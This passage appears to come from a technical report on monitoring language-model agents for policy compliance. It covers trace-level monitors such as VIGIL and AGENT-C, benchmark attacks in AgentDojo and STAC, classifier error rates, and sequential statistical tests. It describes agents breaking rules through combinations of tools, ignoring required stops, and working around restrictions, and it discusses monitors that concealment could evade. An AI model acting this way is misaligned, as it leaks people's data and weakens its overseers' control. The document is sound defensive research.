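Kekatos and colleagues found that their own system failed the first condition. Three tools could place a medical record in a forbidden location without passing through the check, and the agent could issue itself the authorisation that a rule required. They fixed both problems by testing every tool that can place a record and by logging who issued each authorisation. Similarly, a monitor that reads only `pay` events would miss the shop's store-credit tool.

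In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and place guards around them. They accept that a guard may itself need AI, for instance to recognise pedestrians, but want it to differ from the system it checks and to be demonstrably more reliable. This is a demanding standard. If the taxi's switching rule gets its distances from the same camera as the main controller, neither will detect a pedestrian the camera misses.

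Unlike a test before launch, a monitor requires no assumptions about future customers, but each of its verdicts applies only to the conversation it has checked. Finding no violations in October is therefore not enough to draw a conclusion about November. For that, the shop needs either a statistical argument, with the usual assumptions about customers, or a monitor that blocks violations and still meets the four conditions.

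### The monitor as a measuring instrument

The monitor for R1 makes few mistakes because it reads exact fields from the log, but other rules need a classifier. Suppose the agent must never tell a customer someone else's address, and it does so in 1 conversation in 100,000. A classifier catches 95% of these violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. In a month, the shop can expect:

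| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other conversations | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The classifier judges 99.9% of conversations correctly, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags is a real violation. If it also blocks what it flags, the shop interrupts about 1,000 conversations a month that contain no violation. If those interruptions lead to refusals of valid claims, they could use up about a tenth of the refusals R3 allows.

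The share of flagged conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the violation rate, but the shop can correct it. Let p be the violation rate, s the share of violations that the classifier catches, and a its false-alarm rate. The flagged share f is:

f = p·s + (1 − p)·a, so p = (f − a)/(s − a)

With 1,009.5 flags per million conversations, this gives (0.0010095 − 0.001)/(0.95 − 0.001), or 1 in 100,000, which is correct. But the correction is nearly useless in practice when violations are this rare. The number of flags varies by chance by about 32 from month to month, more than three times the number of violations. A small error in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate even more. If the true rate were 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the formula would report 115 violations instead of 10.

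The shop can avoid this problem by having someone read all the flagged conversations. At three minutes each, this takes about 50 hours a month. The reader confirms nine or ten violations, and dividing by 0.95 gives an estimate of about 10 in total. The false-alarm rate no longer matters, but the estimate now depends entirely on the 95% detection rate.

If nobody reads the unflagged conversations, the shop has no way to check that figure. A classifier that catches 95% of 10 violations produces the same 9.5 confirmed cases, on average, as one that catches 10% of 95 violations, and collecting more flags would not distinguish the two. The shop could plant 200 violations and count how many the classifier catches, but this measures detection only for the kinds of violation it planted. If half the real violations were of another kind that the classifier never catches, the corrected rate would be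 half the true one.

A second classifier helps a little in estimating the total number of violations. Suppose the first catches 8 violations and the second catches 6, with 4 caught by both. The second caught half of the first one's 8, so if the two miss cases independently, its 6 are about half of all violations, and the total is about 12. If both tend to miss the same cases, as two classifiers built on similar language models probably would, the true total is higher.

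The direct solution is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but the sample has to be large. If the shop reads 3,000 and finds no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 1 in 1,000, so the classifier could still be missing up to 1,000 violations a month. To bring that limit down to 10 a month, someone would have to read about 300,000 conversations and find no violations.

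The shop can often narrow the search with exact records. The agent can't reveal a customer's address from the shop's files without opening that customer's file, and the log shows every file it opens. If the agent opens another customer's file in only 2,000 conversations a month, someone can read all of them and find every such disclosure, including those the classifier missed.

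## Monitoring language-model agents for policy compliance

The shop's payment gate only has to check one tool. An agent that also reads files, writes notes and sends email can break a policy through a combination of tools, so its monitor has to cover more tools and keep a longer record of the agent's actions.

### Where a check sits and what it can see

Take the shop's rule against telling a customer someone else's address. The agent is answering a question about order 17, and a monitor that looks at one step at a time lets all of this through:

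| Time | Step | Why it is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Opens the file for order 12, which was in the same van | The agent may read any order |
| 10:02 | Adds "driver held up at 8 Elm Road" to the notes on order 17 | The agent may write delivery notes |
| 10:05 | Emails those notes to the customer who placed order 17 | Customers may see notes on their own orders |

The email breaks the rule because 8 Elm Road is the other customer's address. To notice this, a monitor has to know where the address came from. Lotfi and colleagues give a similar example, also without an attacker, in which an agent at a hospital speeds up several discharges. Each discharge is justified, but together they violate the observation period that the care standard requires.

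Monitors differ both in where they intercept actions and in how much history they keep:

| Level | What the monitor sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The name and arguments of the call about to run | What a script does after it starts |
| Operating system | Every program started, file opened and connection made | What the text in a file means |
| Session | All the recorded steps of one task, including those of several agents | Other tasks |
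| Fleet | Actions and totals across all tasks | Anything that doesn't pass through the shared checkpoint |

The first two levels describe where a check runs, and the last two describe which past activity it records. A check on tool calls can also be a session-level check if it keeps a record of earlier calls. That would catch the Elm Road email, but enforcing R2, the daily limit on refunds, requires a fleet-level total.

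### Checking the whole trace with a constraint solver

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe a session-level monitor for agents that use *skills*, which are packages of instructions and tools, often from outside suppliers. Each skill comes with written rules. The monitor, also called VIGIL, works in three stages:

1. It converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or failure) and a short record of the output. Reading a file produces the same kind of event whichever command the agent used.
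2. A language model translates the written rules into a small formal language, using only actions, names and values that appear in the trace. VIGIL reports any rule it can't express this way.
3. A constraint solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all be true together, receives the recorded facts and one rule at a time. If they contradict each other, the trace breaks the rule. The solver also returns a minimal set of conflicting conditions, which identifies the step to block.

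In one recorded run, an agent processed dashcam video for a self-driving system. It estimated the camera's motion, M, and used M to pick out moving objects. The rules required it to validate such intermediate results before using them, but it validated only the final output, which passed every format check. VIGIL writes the rule with a variable, so that if a step uses x, an earlier step must have validated the same x. No earlier step had validated M, so VIGIL identified the step that used M as the one to block.

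The main test used 152 labelled runs, of which 72 broke a rule:

| Method | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model judging the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| Progent (permissions for each tool call) | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec (rules triggered by a single action) | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL caught 95.8% of violations (its recall), and 89.6% of its alarms were correct (its precision). On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, it beat the next best method by less than half a point on a score combining recall and precision. This suggests that most of its advantage comes from using the history. The details of each call matter too, since recall fell to 63.9% when the researchers removed the arguments from the events.

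Violations are much rarer in ordinary use than in this test, so precision would be far lower. If one run in 1,000 broke a rule, precision would be about 1%.

Some of the errors came from translation. One skill had a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, but the translated rule omitted "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that moved a single appointment. Translation also takes most of the time, about 4 seconds per trace compared with 0.27 seconds for the solver. However, a company could translate its rules once and reuse them.

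Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs of published skills from suppliers such as NVIDIA and Databricks, with external commands replaced by dummy versions that only logged what the agent tried to do. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. In one run, the instructions required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was out of date, but the agent continued after the version check failed. In another, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, which was a gap in the policy rather than disobedience by the agent. The true number of violations may be higher than 34, because VIGIL may have missed some.

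### Applying the rules while the model writes

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still generating it. Its rules can refer to both the trace and the company's database. For example, the agent may open an order only if it has already identified the customer by email and the database shows that the order belongs to that customer.

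After the model writes a call, AGENT-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If so, the call runs. If not, AGENT-C deletes the call, makes the rejected choice less likely, and has the model write another. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message and runs nothing.

To delete only part of a call, AGENT-C needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which commercial providers don't fully reveal. With commercial models, it has to reject the whole call and ask again. A small open model tested with this cruder method completed 37% of ordinary retail tasks instead of 42%.

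They tested AGENT-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers contact a shop or an airline that has written policies. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

| Model | Setting | Without AGENT-C | With AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 71.0% | 73.6% |
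| GPT-5 | Airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shop | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Airline | 12.0% | 39.3% |

Every run with AGENT-C obeyed the rules. AGENT-C is designed to guarantee this, so the completion rates are more informative, and they rose in every comparison. In 17 further shop tasks, the customer wanted something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but still took the harmful action in 29% of these runs, compared with none under AGENT-C. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help. With a larger Qwen model, the checks made ordinary tasks take 44% longer than they did without any restrictions.

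### Carrying a classifier's doubt through the trace

VIGIL and AGENT-C treat each fact as true or false. If a fact comes from a classifier, someone has to choose the score above which the fact counts as true, and this threshold can hide a risk that builds up over several steps.

Suppose the refund agent is about to send a courier a summary of three customer messages. A classifier estimates that the messages have 20%, 15% and 10% chances of containing medical information. The shop blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more.

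| Method | Calculation | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each message separately | Each is below 30% | Counted as none | Send |
| Combine them, assuming independence | 1 − 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 | 38.8% | Block |
| Combine them, assuming the worst case | 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 | 45% | Block |

In the worst case, no two of the messages ever both contain medical information, so the total risk is the sum of the three risks.

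*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes this worst case for a whole trace. One of its examples shows why assuming independence is unsafe. An agent runs a file through a redaction tool, combines the result with a second file and emails both to an outsider. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the tool fails 10% of the time, and the second file has a 20% chance of being sensitive. If these events are independent, the risk of a leak is 27.2%. But the tool might fail only on sensitive files, and the second file might be sensitive only when the tool works. The risk is then 10% + 20% = 30%, so a monitor with a 30% limit would block the email.

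Finding the exact worst-case risk means considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The method instead tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts, so its estimate may be too high but is never too low. On recorded command-line tasks with a 50% risk limit, it blocked every run whose worst-case risk was over the limit and no others, taking about 0.2 seconds per run. Applying a threshold to each fact separately missed 30% of the risky runs. Assuming the facts were independent also missed 30%, or 17% when using the highest plausible probability for each fact.

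This test used random probabilities instead of real classifier outputs, and it counted the exact worst-case risk of each run as the correct answer. It shows that the calculation is accurate, but it doesn't measure how many real leaks the monitor would stop. The method also assumes that an attacker can't influence the classifier's errors. In long tasks, the worst-case estimate can become too high to be useful. If an agent combines 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, and the monitor will block everything the agent tries to send.

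### Enforcement in the operating system and across agents

*ActPlane* puts its checks in the core of the operating system, so they also cover what scripts do after the agent starts them. In instruction files from 64 software projects, the researchers found 1,361 policies for agents. A computer could check 83% of these by observing actions or reading files, and 16% required it to relate several events, as in "run the tests before committing". On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. It slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a heavier computing job by up to 8.4%. It doesn't inspect the contents of files, so it can't tell whose address is in an email.

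*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) routes the actions of several agents through one checkpoint. In the paper's example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. The checkpoint records sensitive values when an agent first reads them and checks later actions for them, so it doesn't rely on any agent to report where its information came from. On 1,220 cases from a public benchmark, it caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and interfered with 2.0% of safe ones.

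This checkpoint's memory covers one session, so it couldn't enforce R2. A fleet-level total could, but it can fail when agents check it at the same time. If refunds so far come to $9,900 and two agents check the total at the same moment, both could be cleared to issue an $80 refund, bringing the total to $10,060. To prevent this, the gate has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step.

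### What recorded runs leave out

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, through a formal monitor. In AgentDojo, agents encounter malicious instructions in emails and other material, while STAC contains attacks whose steps look harmless individually. The monitor used five general rules similar to R1, such as "no payment without earlier approval".

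| Runs | Number | Share that triggered an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Ordinary runs in AgentDojo | 123 | 29.3% |
| Attacks in STAC | 483 | 71.8% |

The AgentDojo benchmark is largely the reason the monitor stopped 29% of ordinary work, a rate that would make it unusable. The researchers found no approvals in the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they searched, so a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment. The user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so no one has a chance to approve anything. STAC allows more conversation, but the user gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 attacks. In 52.5% of 1,980 τ-bench runs, by contrast, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything.

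Neither security benchmark records the time of each event or the state of the system before and after it, so their data can't be used to test a rule that approvals expire after 30 days. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the information and an identifier for any approval.

Where account history was available, even a limited amount reduced false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general payment rule flagged 44% of ordinary runs. A rule that flagged only payments to recipients missing from earlier account records reduced this to 24%, but it also caught fewer attacks (70%, down from 79%). This comparison included only 25 ordinary banking runs, but false alarms also fell clearly in a larger set of 700 pooled from many models.

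An alarm also has to come early enough to stop the attack. With the five general rules, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52% of AgentDojo's successful attacks and at that call in another 18%. A monitor that blocked actions might therefore have stopped up to 70% of these attacks. The replay doesn't show whether it would have, because a blocked agent may try something else.

### Does blocking leave a useful agent?

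In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do after one of their actions is blocked. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted 165 τ-bench tasks three times each under three arrangements, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the first arrangement, the model acted directly. In the second, it planned each step and checked its proposed actions. In the third, it did the same but was given the company's written policy for the checking stage.

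The checks intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After an intervention, they completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none of the harder shop tasks. Checking also multiplied the text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8.

The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because the paper gives it once as a share of actions and once as a share of runs, which are different quantities. More importantly, intercepting an action did not always prevent it. If the checker rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the third so the task could continue. The researchers counted any resulting violations, so some of the unsafe runs reflect this design choice rather than a limit on what enforcement can do.

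In AGENT-C, published a few months earlier, enforcement had the opposite effect on the same benchmark, increasing the share of tasks completed within the rules. AGENT-C never runs a rejected call, and its checks use exact rules and database records instead of a small model's judgment. Stronger models can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen3-8B also improved greatly. But the two studies used different simulated customers and conversation length limits, so they don't isolate the cause. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax as very uncertain because it comes from a single unreplicated study.

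The newer systems give some reason for optimism, but their main results don't measure the same thing. OpenAgentFlow's 2.0% rate of interference with safe actions doesn't show how many tasks the agents finished. If a monitor wrongly blocks 2% of safe steps and a task takes 20 steps, about a third of tasks will meet at least one wrong block. Whether those tasks still succeed depends on how well the agent recovers, and Sah and colleagues found that their models recovered badly. The shop can test this by measuring completed tasks and violations in the same runs, with the monitor on and off.

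### Doing the same task reliably

τ-bench uses *pass^k* to measure whether an agent handles the same request properly every time, which an average completion rate doesn't show. The metric is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. A task the agent completes with probability p contributes pᵏ.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%. Another agent might always complete 80% of the tasks and never complete the rest, which gives a pass^8 of 80%. The second agent is easier to manage, because the shop can find the tasks it fails and send them to staff.

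τ-bench (2024) reported that GPT-4o scored below 25% on pass^8 (the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts) for retail tasks. Later models have much higher average success rates, but an average only bounds pass^8. With AGENT-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of retail tasks, so its pass^8 could be anywhere from 18% to 80.5%.

The same calculation applies to policy compliance. Without AGENT-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary shop runs, so its chance of complying eight times in a row is between 56% and 93%. AGENT-C raises that chance to 100% for the rules it enforces, although the agent may still complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

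### Production monitoring and the difference between coverage and detection

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most capable models, to monitor 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor reads each session after it ends, including the tool calls and the agent's private reasoning, and looks for conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. Serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes, which is fast enough to investigate an incident and limit further damage, but too slow to stop an agent from deleting a file.

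The 99.9% is *coverage*, the share of traffic that the monitor reads, rather than *detection*, the share of violations that it flags. If 1,000 sessions each contain a violation, and the monitor reads 99.9% of them but flags only 60% of the violations it reads, it flags about 599. Reading every session would add about one more, while raising the 60% to 90% would add about 300.

The share of traffic that is monitored may also differ from the share of violations that is monitored. OpenAI said that the unmonitored sessions came mainly from custom or local setups. If those sessions contained half of all violations, the monitor could find at most half, even though it reads 99.9% of the traffic.

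OpenAI reported that its agents were sometimes too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, but that it had found no sabotage or scheming. That is reassuring only to the extent that its monitor can detect sabotage and scheming. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, but the cases employees notice are probably easier to detect than most. Planting violations that are hard to spot would give a better estimate of the detection rate. OpenAI has said that testing its monitor against deliberate concealment is a high priority.

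## Keeping a guarantee valid as the system and its use change

Suppose the shop's agent passes its tests in March. By June the shop has rewritten the prompt twice, the supplier has replaced the language model, and customers have found new arguments for a refund. The shop has to keep collecting evidence so that its claim about R1, the rule on approvals, stays up to date. But ordinary confidence bounds become unreliable when someone checks them repeatedly as new evidence arrives.

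### Checking the same limit every day

A 95% confidence bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong at a single planned check, and each further check adds another chance of error. If the shop ran a fresh test each day with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). If it adds each day's data to the earlier data, successive checks overlap, so the chance of a false alarm still grows, but more slowly. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of a treatment with no effect and checked the accumulating data 100 times. The usual 5% rule gave a false positive in 37.6% of the studies, compared with 2.2% for a method designed for repeated checks.

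The shop could divide its 5% among the checks. This restores the guarantee, but *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that it wastes evidence because it ignores the overlap between the checks.

### Measuring evidence by betting

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that stay valid however often the data are checked. An imaginary sceptic starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis, run after run, at odds that offer no expected gain if the hypothesis is true. If the sceptic gets rich anyway, the hypothesis is probably false.

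The sceptic must place each bet before seeing the outcome, but may use everything seen earlier and may stop at any time. The sceptic's wealth is an *e-process*, a quantity that is never negative and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the sceptic stops. *Ville's inequality* limits how often luck alone can make it large:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose many sceptics bet against a true hypothesis and each stops on reaching $20. Their average wealth is at most $1, so at most 1 in 20 can have $20. The shop can therefore reject a hypothesis whenever the wealth reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true one over the whole period. The risk limit for barrier certificates came from the same argument.

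### Certifying a low rate

To show that the agent breaks R1 in fewer than b = 1 in 100,000 conversations, the sceptic bets against the hypothesis that the rate is b or higher. If the sceptic stakes a fraction c of the current wealth on each run, the wealth changes as follows:

- After a clean run, multiply it by 1 + c·b/(1 − b).
- After a violation, multiply it by 1 − c.

If the true rate is p, the expected factor is 1 + c(b − p)/(1 − b), which is at most 1 whenever p is at least b.

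The boldest bet stakes everything (c = 1). It reaches $20 after 299,572 clean runs, exactly as many as the zero-failure formula requires, but a single violation ruins the sceptic for good. A half-size bet (c = 0.5) needs about 600,000 clean runs. A violation only halves the wealth, which about 139,000 more clean runs make good. The sceptic can also put 50 cents on each strategy and add up the results:

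| Violations | Fixed number of runs | Half-size bet | 50 cents on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 599,000 | 353,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 738,000 | 876,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 876,000 | 1.02 million |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 1.29 million | 1.43 million |

With the bets, the shop can decide to continue after seeing a violation and still claim 95% confidence, as long as it chose its betting strategy beforehand. The fixed-number test doesn't allow this.

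A *confidence sequence* comes from betting against every possible violation rate at once and keeping the rates not yet rejected. With half-size bets, the upper limit after n runs and k violations is about (6.0 + 1.4k)/n. After a million runs with two violations, this is 8.8 per million, compared with 6.3 for an ordinary bound that allows only one look at the data. In the long run, the limit settles about 39% above the observed rate, so an operator with many violations would want smaller bets.

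If the violation rate changes over time, bets of constant size certify only the average rate since the start. For example, if the rate is 1 in a million for five months and 1 in 20,000 in the sixth, the average is still below a limit of 1 in 100,000, although the current rate is five times that limit.

### Raising an alarm when the rate rises

To detect deterioration, the sceptic bets the other way, against the hypothesis that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Suppose the shop most wants to detect a tenfold rise to 1 in 10,000. If the rate has risen to that level, wealth grows fastest on average when each run multiplies it by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the run's outcome at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. A violation multiplies the wealth by 10, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.9999/0.99999, or about 0.99991.

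The average time to an alarm is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth of the logarithm of wealth, a relation that Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) make precise in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*. At the higher rate:

growth per run = 0.0001 · ln 10 + 0.9999 · ln(0.9999/0.99999) ≈ 0.00014

runs to an alarm ≈ ln 20 / 0.00014 ≈ 21,400

The true average is nearer 27,500 runs, because wealth rises in tenfold jumps and usually overshoots $20. The shop handles about 33,000 conversations a day, so the alarm typically comes within a day. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A similar bet designed to detect a doubling of the rate needs about 775,000 runs, or more than three weeks.

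These times assume that the rate rises just as the betting starts. If the agent first has a good month, the sceptic loses nearly everything and needs about 500,000 runs at the higher rate, roughly two weeks, to recover and reach $20. Change detectors solve this by letting new sceptics join. If L is the factor for the latest run, two classic rules update the evidence M as follows:

- CUSUM: new M = L · max(M, 1)
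- Shiryaev–Roberts: new M = L · (M + 1)

CUSUM resets the accumulated evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds 1 to it before each new observation. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends both rules to e-processes that make few assumptions about the data. The guarantee is weaker because a detector that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. With an alarm threshold of 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations.

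A threshold of 20 would therefore guarantee an average of only 20 conversations between false alarms. To average at least a year between false alarms, the shop needs a threshold of 12 million. Detecting the tenfold rise then takes about 116,000 conversations, or three and a half days.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) used restarts to monitor models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more homeowners do so, but the model may still rank borrowers correctly. The test therefore takes each month's number of early repayments as given and checks only which loans were repaid. In April 2018, more than two years after monitoring began, it raised an alarm for a model left unchanged since 2015. It raised an alarm in less than 2% of simulations of the same length with no change.

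### How much old evidence still counts

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompts, models, retrieval systems, tools, user feedback and refusal policies among the things that can change after deployment. The grader can change too. Each kind of change leaves different evidence usable:

| What changed | What still counts | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and their requests | The violation rate for each kind of conversation | Only the mix has changed |
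| Tools, data or surroundings | Runs that never used the changed part | The agent behaves as before elsewhere |
| Model or prompt | Proofs about other parts, such as the payment gate | For old test runs to count, the new version must be no worse |
| Policy | Old traces, checked against the new rule | The agent would have acted the same way under the new rule |
| Grader | Old traces, graded again | The log contains what the new grader needs |

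In the earlier example, requests for refunds on gift cards caused 5 of the 6 violations per million conversations. If these requests become ten times as common, the shop can predict a rate of 51 violations per million without further tests. But if customers also become more insistent, the agent's measured violation rate on gift-card requests is out of date.

If the shop lowers the limit in R1 from $100 to $80, its old logs will contain many unapproved $90 refunds. Those refunds were allowed at the time, so they are weak evidence of how an agent with new instructions would behave.

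When the shop changes its model or prompt, it can compare the new version with the old one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for language-model systems, measures the share of requests for which two successive versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering or escalating. This comparison identifies requests to inspect, but it misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

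The comparison can also extend the old version's guarantee to the new version. The new version's violation rate is at most the old rate plus the share of conversations in which only the new version breaks the rule. But to show that this share is below 1 in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 paired runs without such a case, as many as it would need to test the new version from scratch.

### Updates that outpace the evidence

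If the shop updates its agent every week, each version handles only about 230,000 conversations, so live traffic can't provide the 300,000 clean runs even if nothing goes wrong.

The chance of issuing at least one wrong certificate also grows with each update. If every version were just over the limit, and each had a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance of at least one wrong pass in a year of weekly updates would be 93%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) makes the same point and limits the total chance of error by dividing the allowed total among the certificates. Dividing it equally among 52 updates would raise the shop's requirement to about 695,000 clean runs per version.

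The same paper shows that reusing old evidence after changing a model can push a system past its error limit. In its test, a smaller language model replaced the original in a document-retrieval system, with a target miss rate below 10%. The miss rate was 9.9% with settings calibrated on fresh data, but 16.4% with settings calibrated on the old model's scores.

An alarm is easier to keep valid after an update than a certificate. The alarm's bet against "the rate is at most 1 in 100,000" applies to whichever version is running, so its false-alarm guarantee holds after every update. A certificate relies on past good behaviour, and the new version may behave worse.

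*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies e-processes to language models that keep learning while in use, such as a hospital assistant updated weekly. A program checks each answer, such as for dosage errors, and at most 5% of released answers may fail. The method runs a separate e-process for each of 15 confidence thresholds and releases answers at the most permissive threshold that an e-process has certified. A longer version discards old certificates at set times. Of the ten methods compared, it was the only one that met its guarantee and kept releasing answers in every test, including 10,300 rounds in which the models were learning.

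The guarantee assumes that less confident answers fail more often and that failure rates change little between resets. It also allows the failure rate to exceed the limit by an amount proportional to 1/√N after N released answers. That is acceptable for a 5% limit, but reducing the excess to about 1 in 100,000 would take on the order of 10 billion answers.

### Telling a changed grader from a changed system

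When a language model grades an agent's conversations, a falling score may mean that the agent got worse or that the supplier updated the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with 200 fixed examples that people have already graded. The current grader re-scores one of these after every few conversations, and an e-process tracks the grader's disagreement with the human grades. Changes in the agent can't affect the fixed examples, so a shift in the disagreement must come from the grader.

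Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset, after about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 on another. It never attributed the change to the system, partly because the new grader was more lenient and the main monitor detects only falling scores. In a harder test, Li told the grader to be stricter. The method attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second.

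The fixed examples must provide evidence faster than the main monitor does. With only 50 examples and less frequent re-scoring, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated grader changes to the system. It could also miss a grader change that affects only conversations unlike any of the examples. Still, the e-process raised a false alarm in 3% of runs where nothing had changed, compared with 75% for an ordinary test repeated after each new score.

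### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Refund claims always look different after Christmas, so an alarm for any change in the inputs would go off every January. Podkopaev and Ramdas test instead whether a deployed model's *risk*, its average loss or error rate, has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. Their monitor compares two limits:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper limit U on the risk from labelled examples.
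2. During deployment, keep updating a lower limit L on the average risk so far, using a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when L > U + tolerance.

If each limit has a 2.5% error rate, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the inputs keep changing. In a test on distorted images of handwritten digits, shifting the image reduced accuracy most, although people would hardly notice the shift. Other distortions did not reduce accuracy enough to trigger an alarm.

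The delay in detecting a change depends on how harmful the change is. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected delay for its method that varies inversely with the rise in risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor is also slower after a long good period, because it averages from the start and the earlier results dilute a recent deterioration.

### Labels that arrive late or never

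R3 limits refusals of valid claims, but the shop may learn only weeks later whether a claim was valid. An alarm based on confirmed outcomes therefore reflects how the agent behaved weeks earlier. If confirmation takes 30 days, the agent handles another million conversations in the meantime.

Checking also takes time. If the refusal rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, a likelihood-ratio test needs about 460 checked valid claims to detect the change, which takes about a month at 15 a day. The shop should choose these claims at random, because checking only complaints would miss customers who gave up without complaining.

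Evaluators can reduce human labeling by having a model grade many cases and using a few human checks to correct its bias. Suppose the model estimates a refusal rate of 2.6% for the unchecked claims. For the checked claims, it estimates 2.3%, but the true rate is 1.5%. The corrected estimate is 2.6 − (2.3 − 1.5) = 1.8%. This works even if the model is a poor grader, although a better one makes the estimate more precise.

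Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built this correction into Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They tested it on a small question-answering language model, with one human label and 15 model-made labels at each step. They added harder questions from step 200, and the average risk crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone. This gain is modest. They also allowed a false-alarm rate of at least 15%, so a stricter monitor would react later.

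While it waits for labels, the shop can watch *proxies*, such as the mix of requests or the agent's confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The proxies detected every simulated change that altered the inputs, but missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Similarly, if fraudsters learn to send fake photographs of broken vases that look just like genuine ones, no proxy based on the photographs will detect the change.

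### Checking a certificate during operation

Barrier certificates can go out of date too. A certificate assigns each state a number B that should not rise on average, and Cao and colleagues bet against this assumption during operation. If B changes by d in one step, they multiply their wealth by 1 + λd. They choose λ based on earlier steps, keeping it small enough that their wealth can't become negative.

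The refund queue described earlier shows how much evidence this can take. Its certificate assumed that new arrivals make up a third of events and cleared refunds the rest. Suppose the share of arrivals rises to 40%. The fastest-growing bet multiplies wealth by 1.2 for an arrival and 0.9 for a clearance, and needs about 310 events to reach $20. A day that starts with three refunds waiting lasts about 15 events, so a monitor that restarts each morning would rarely detect the change. One that carries its wealth over to the next day would detect it in about three weeks.

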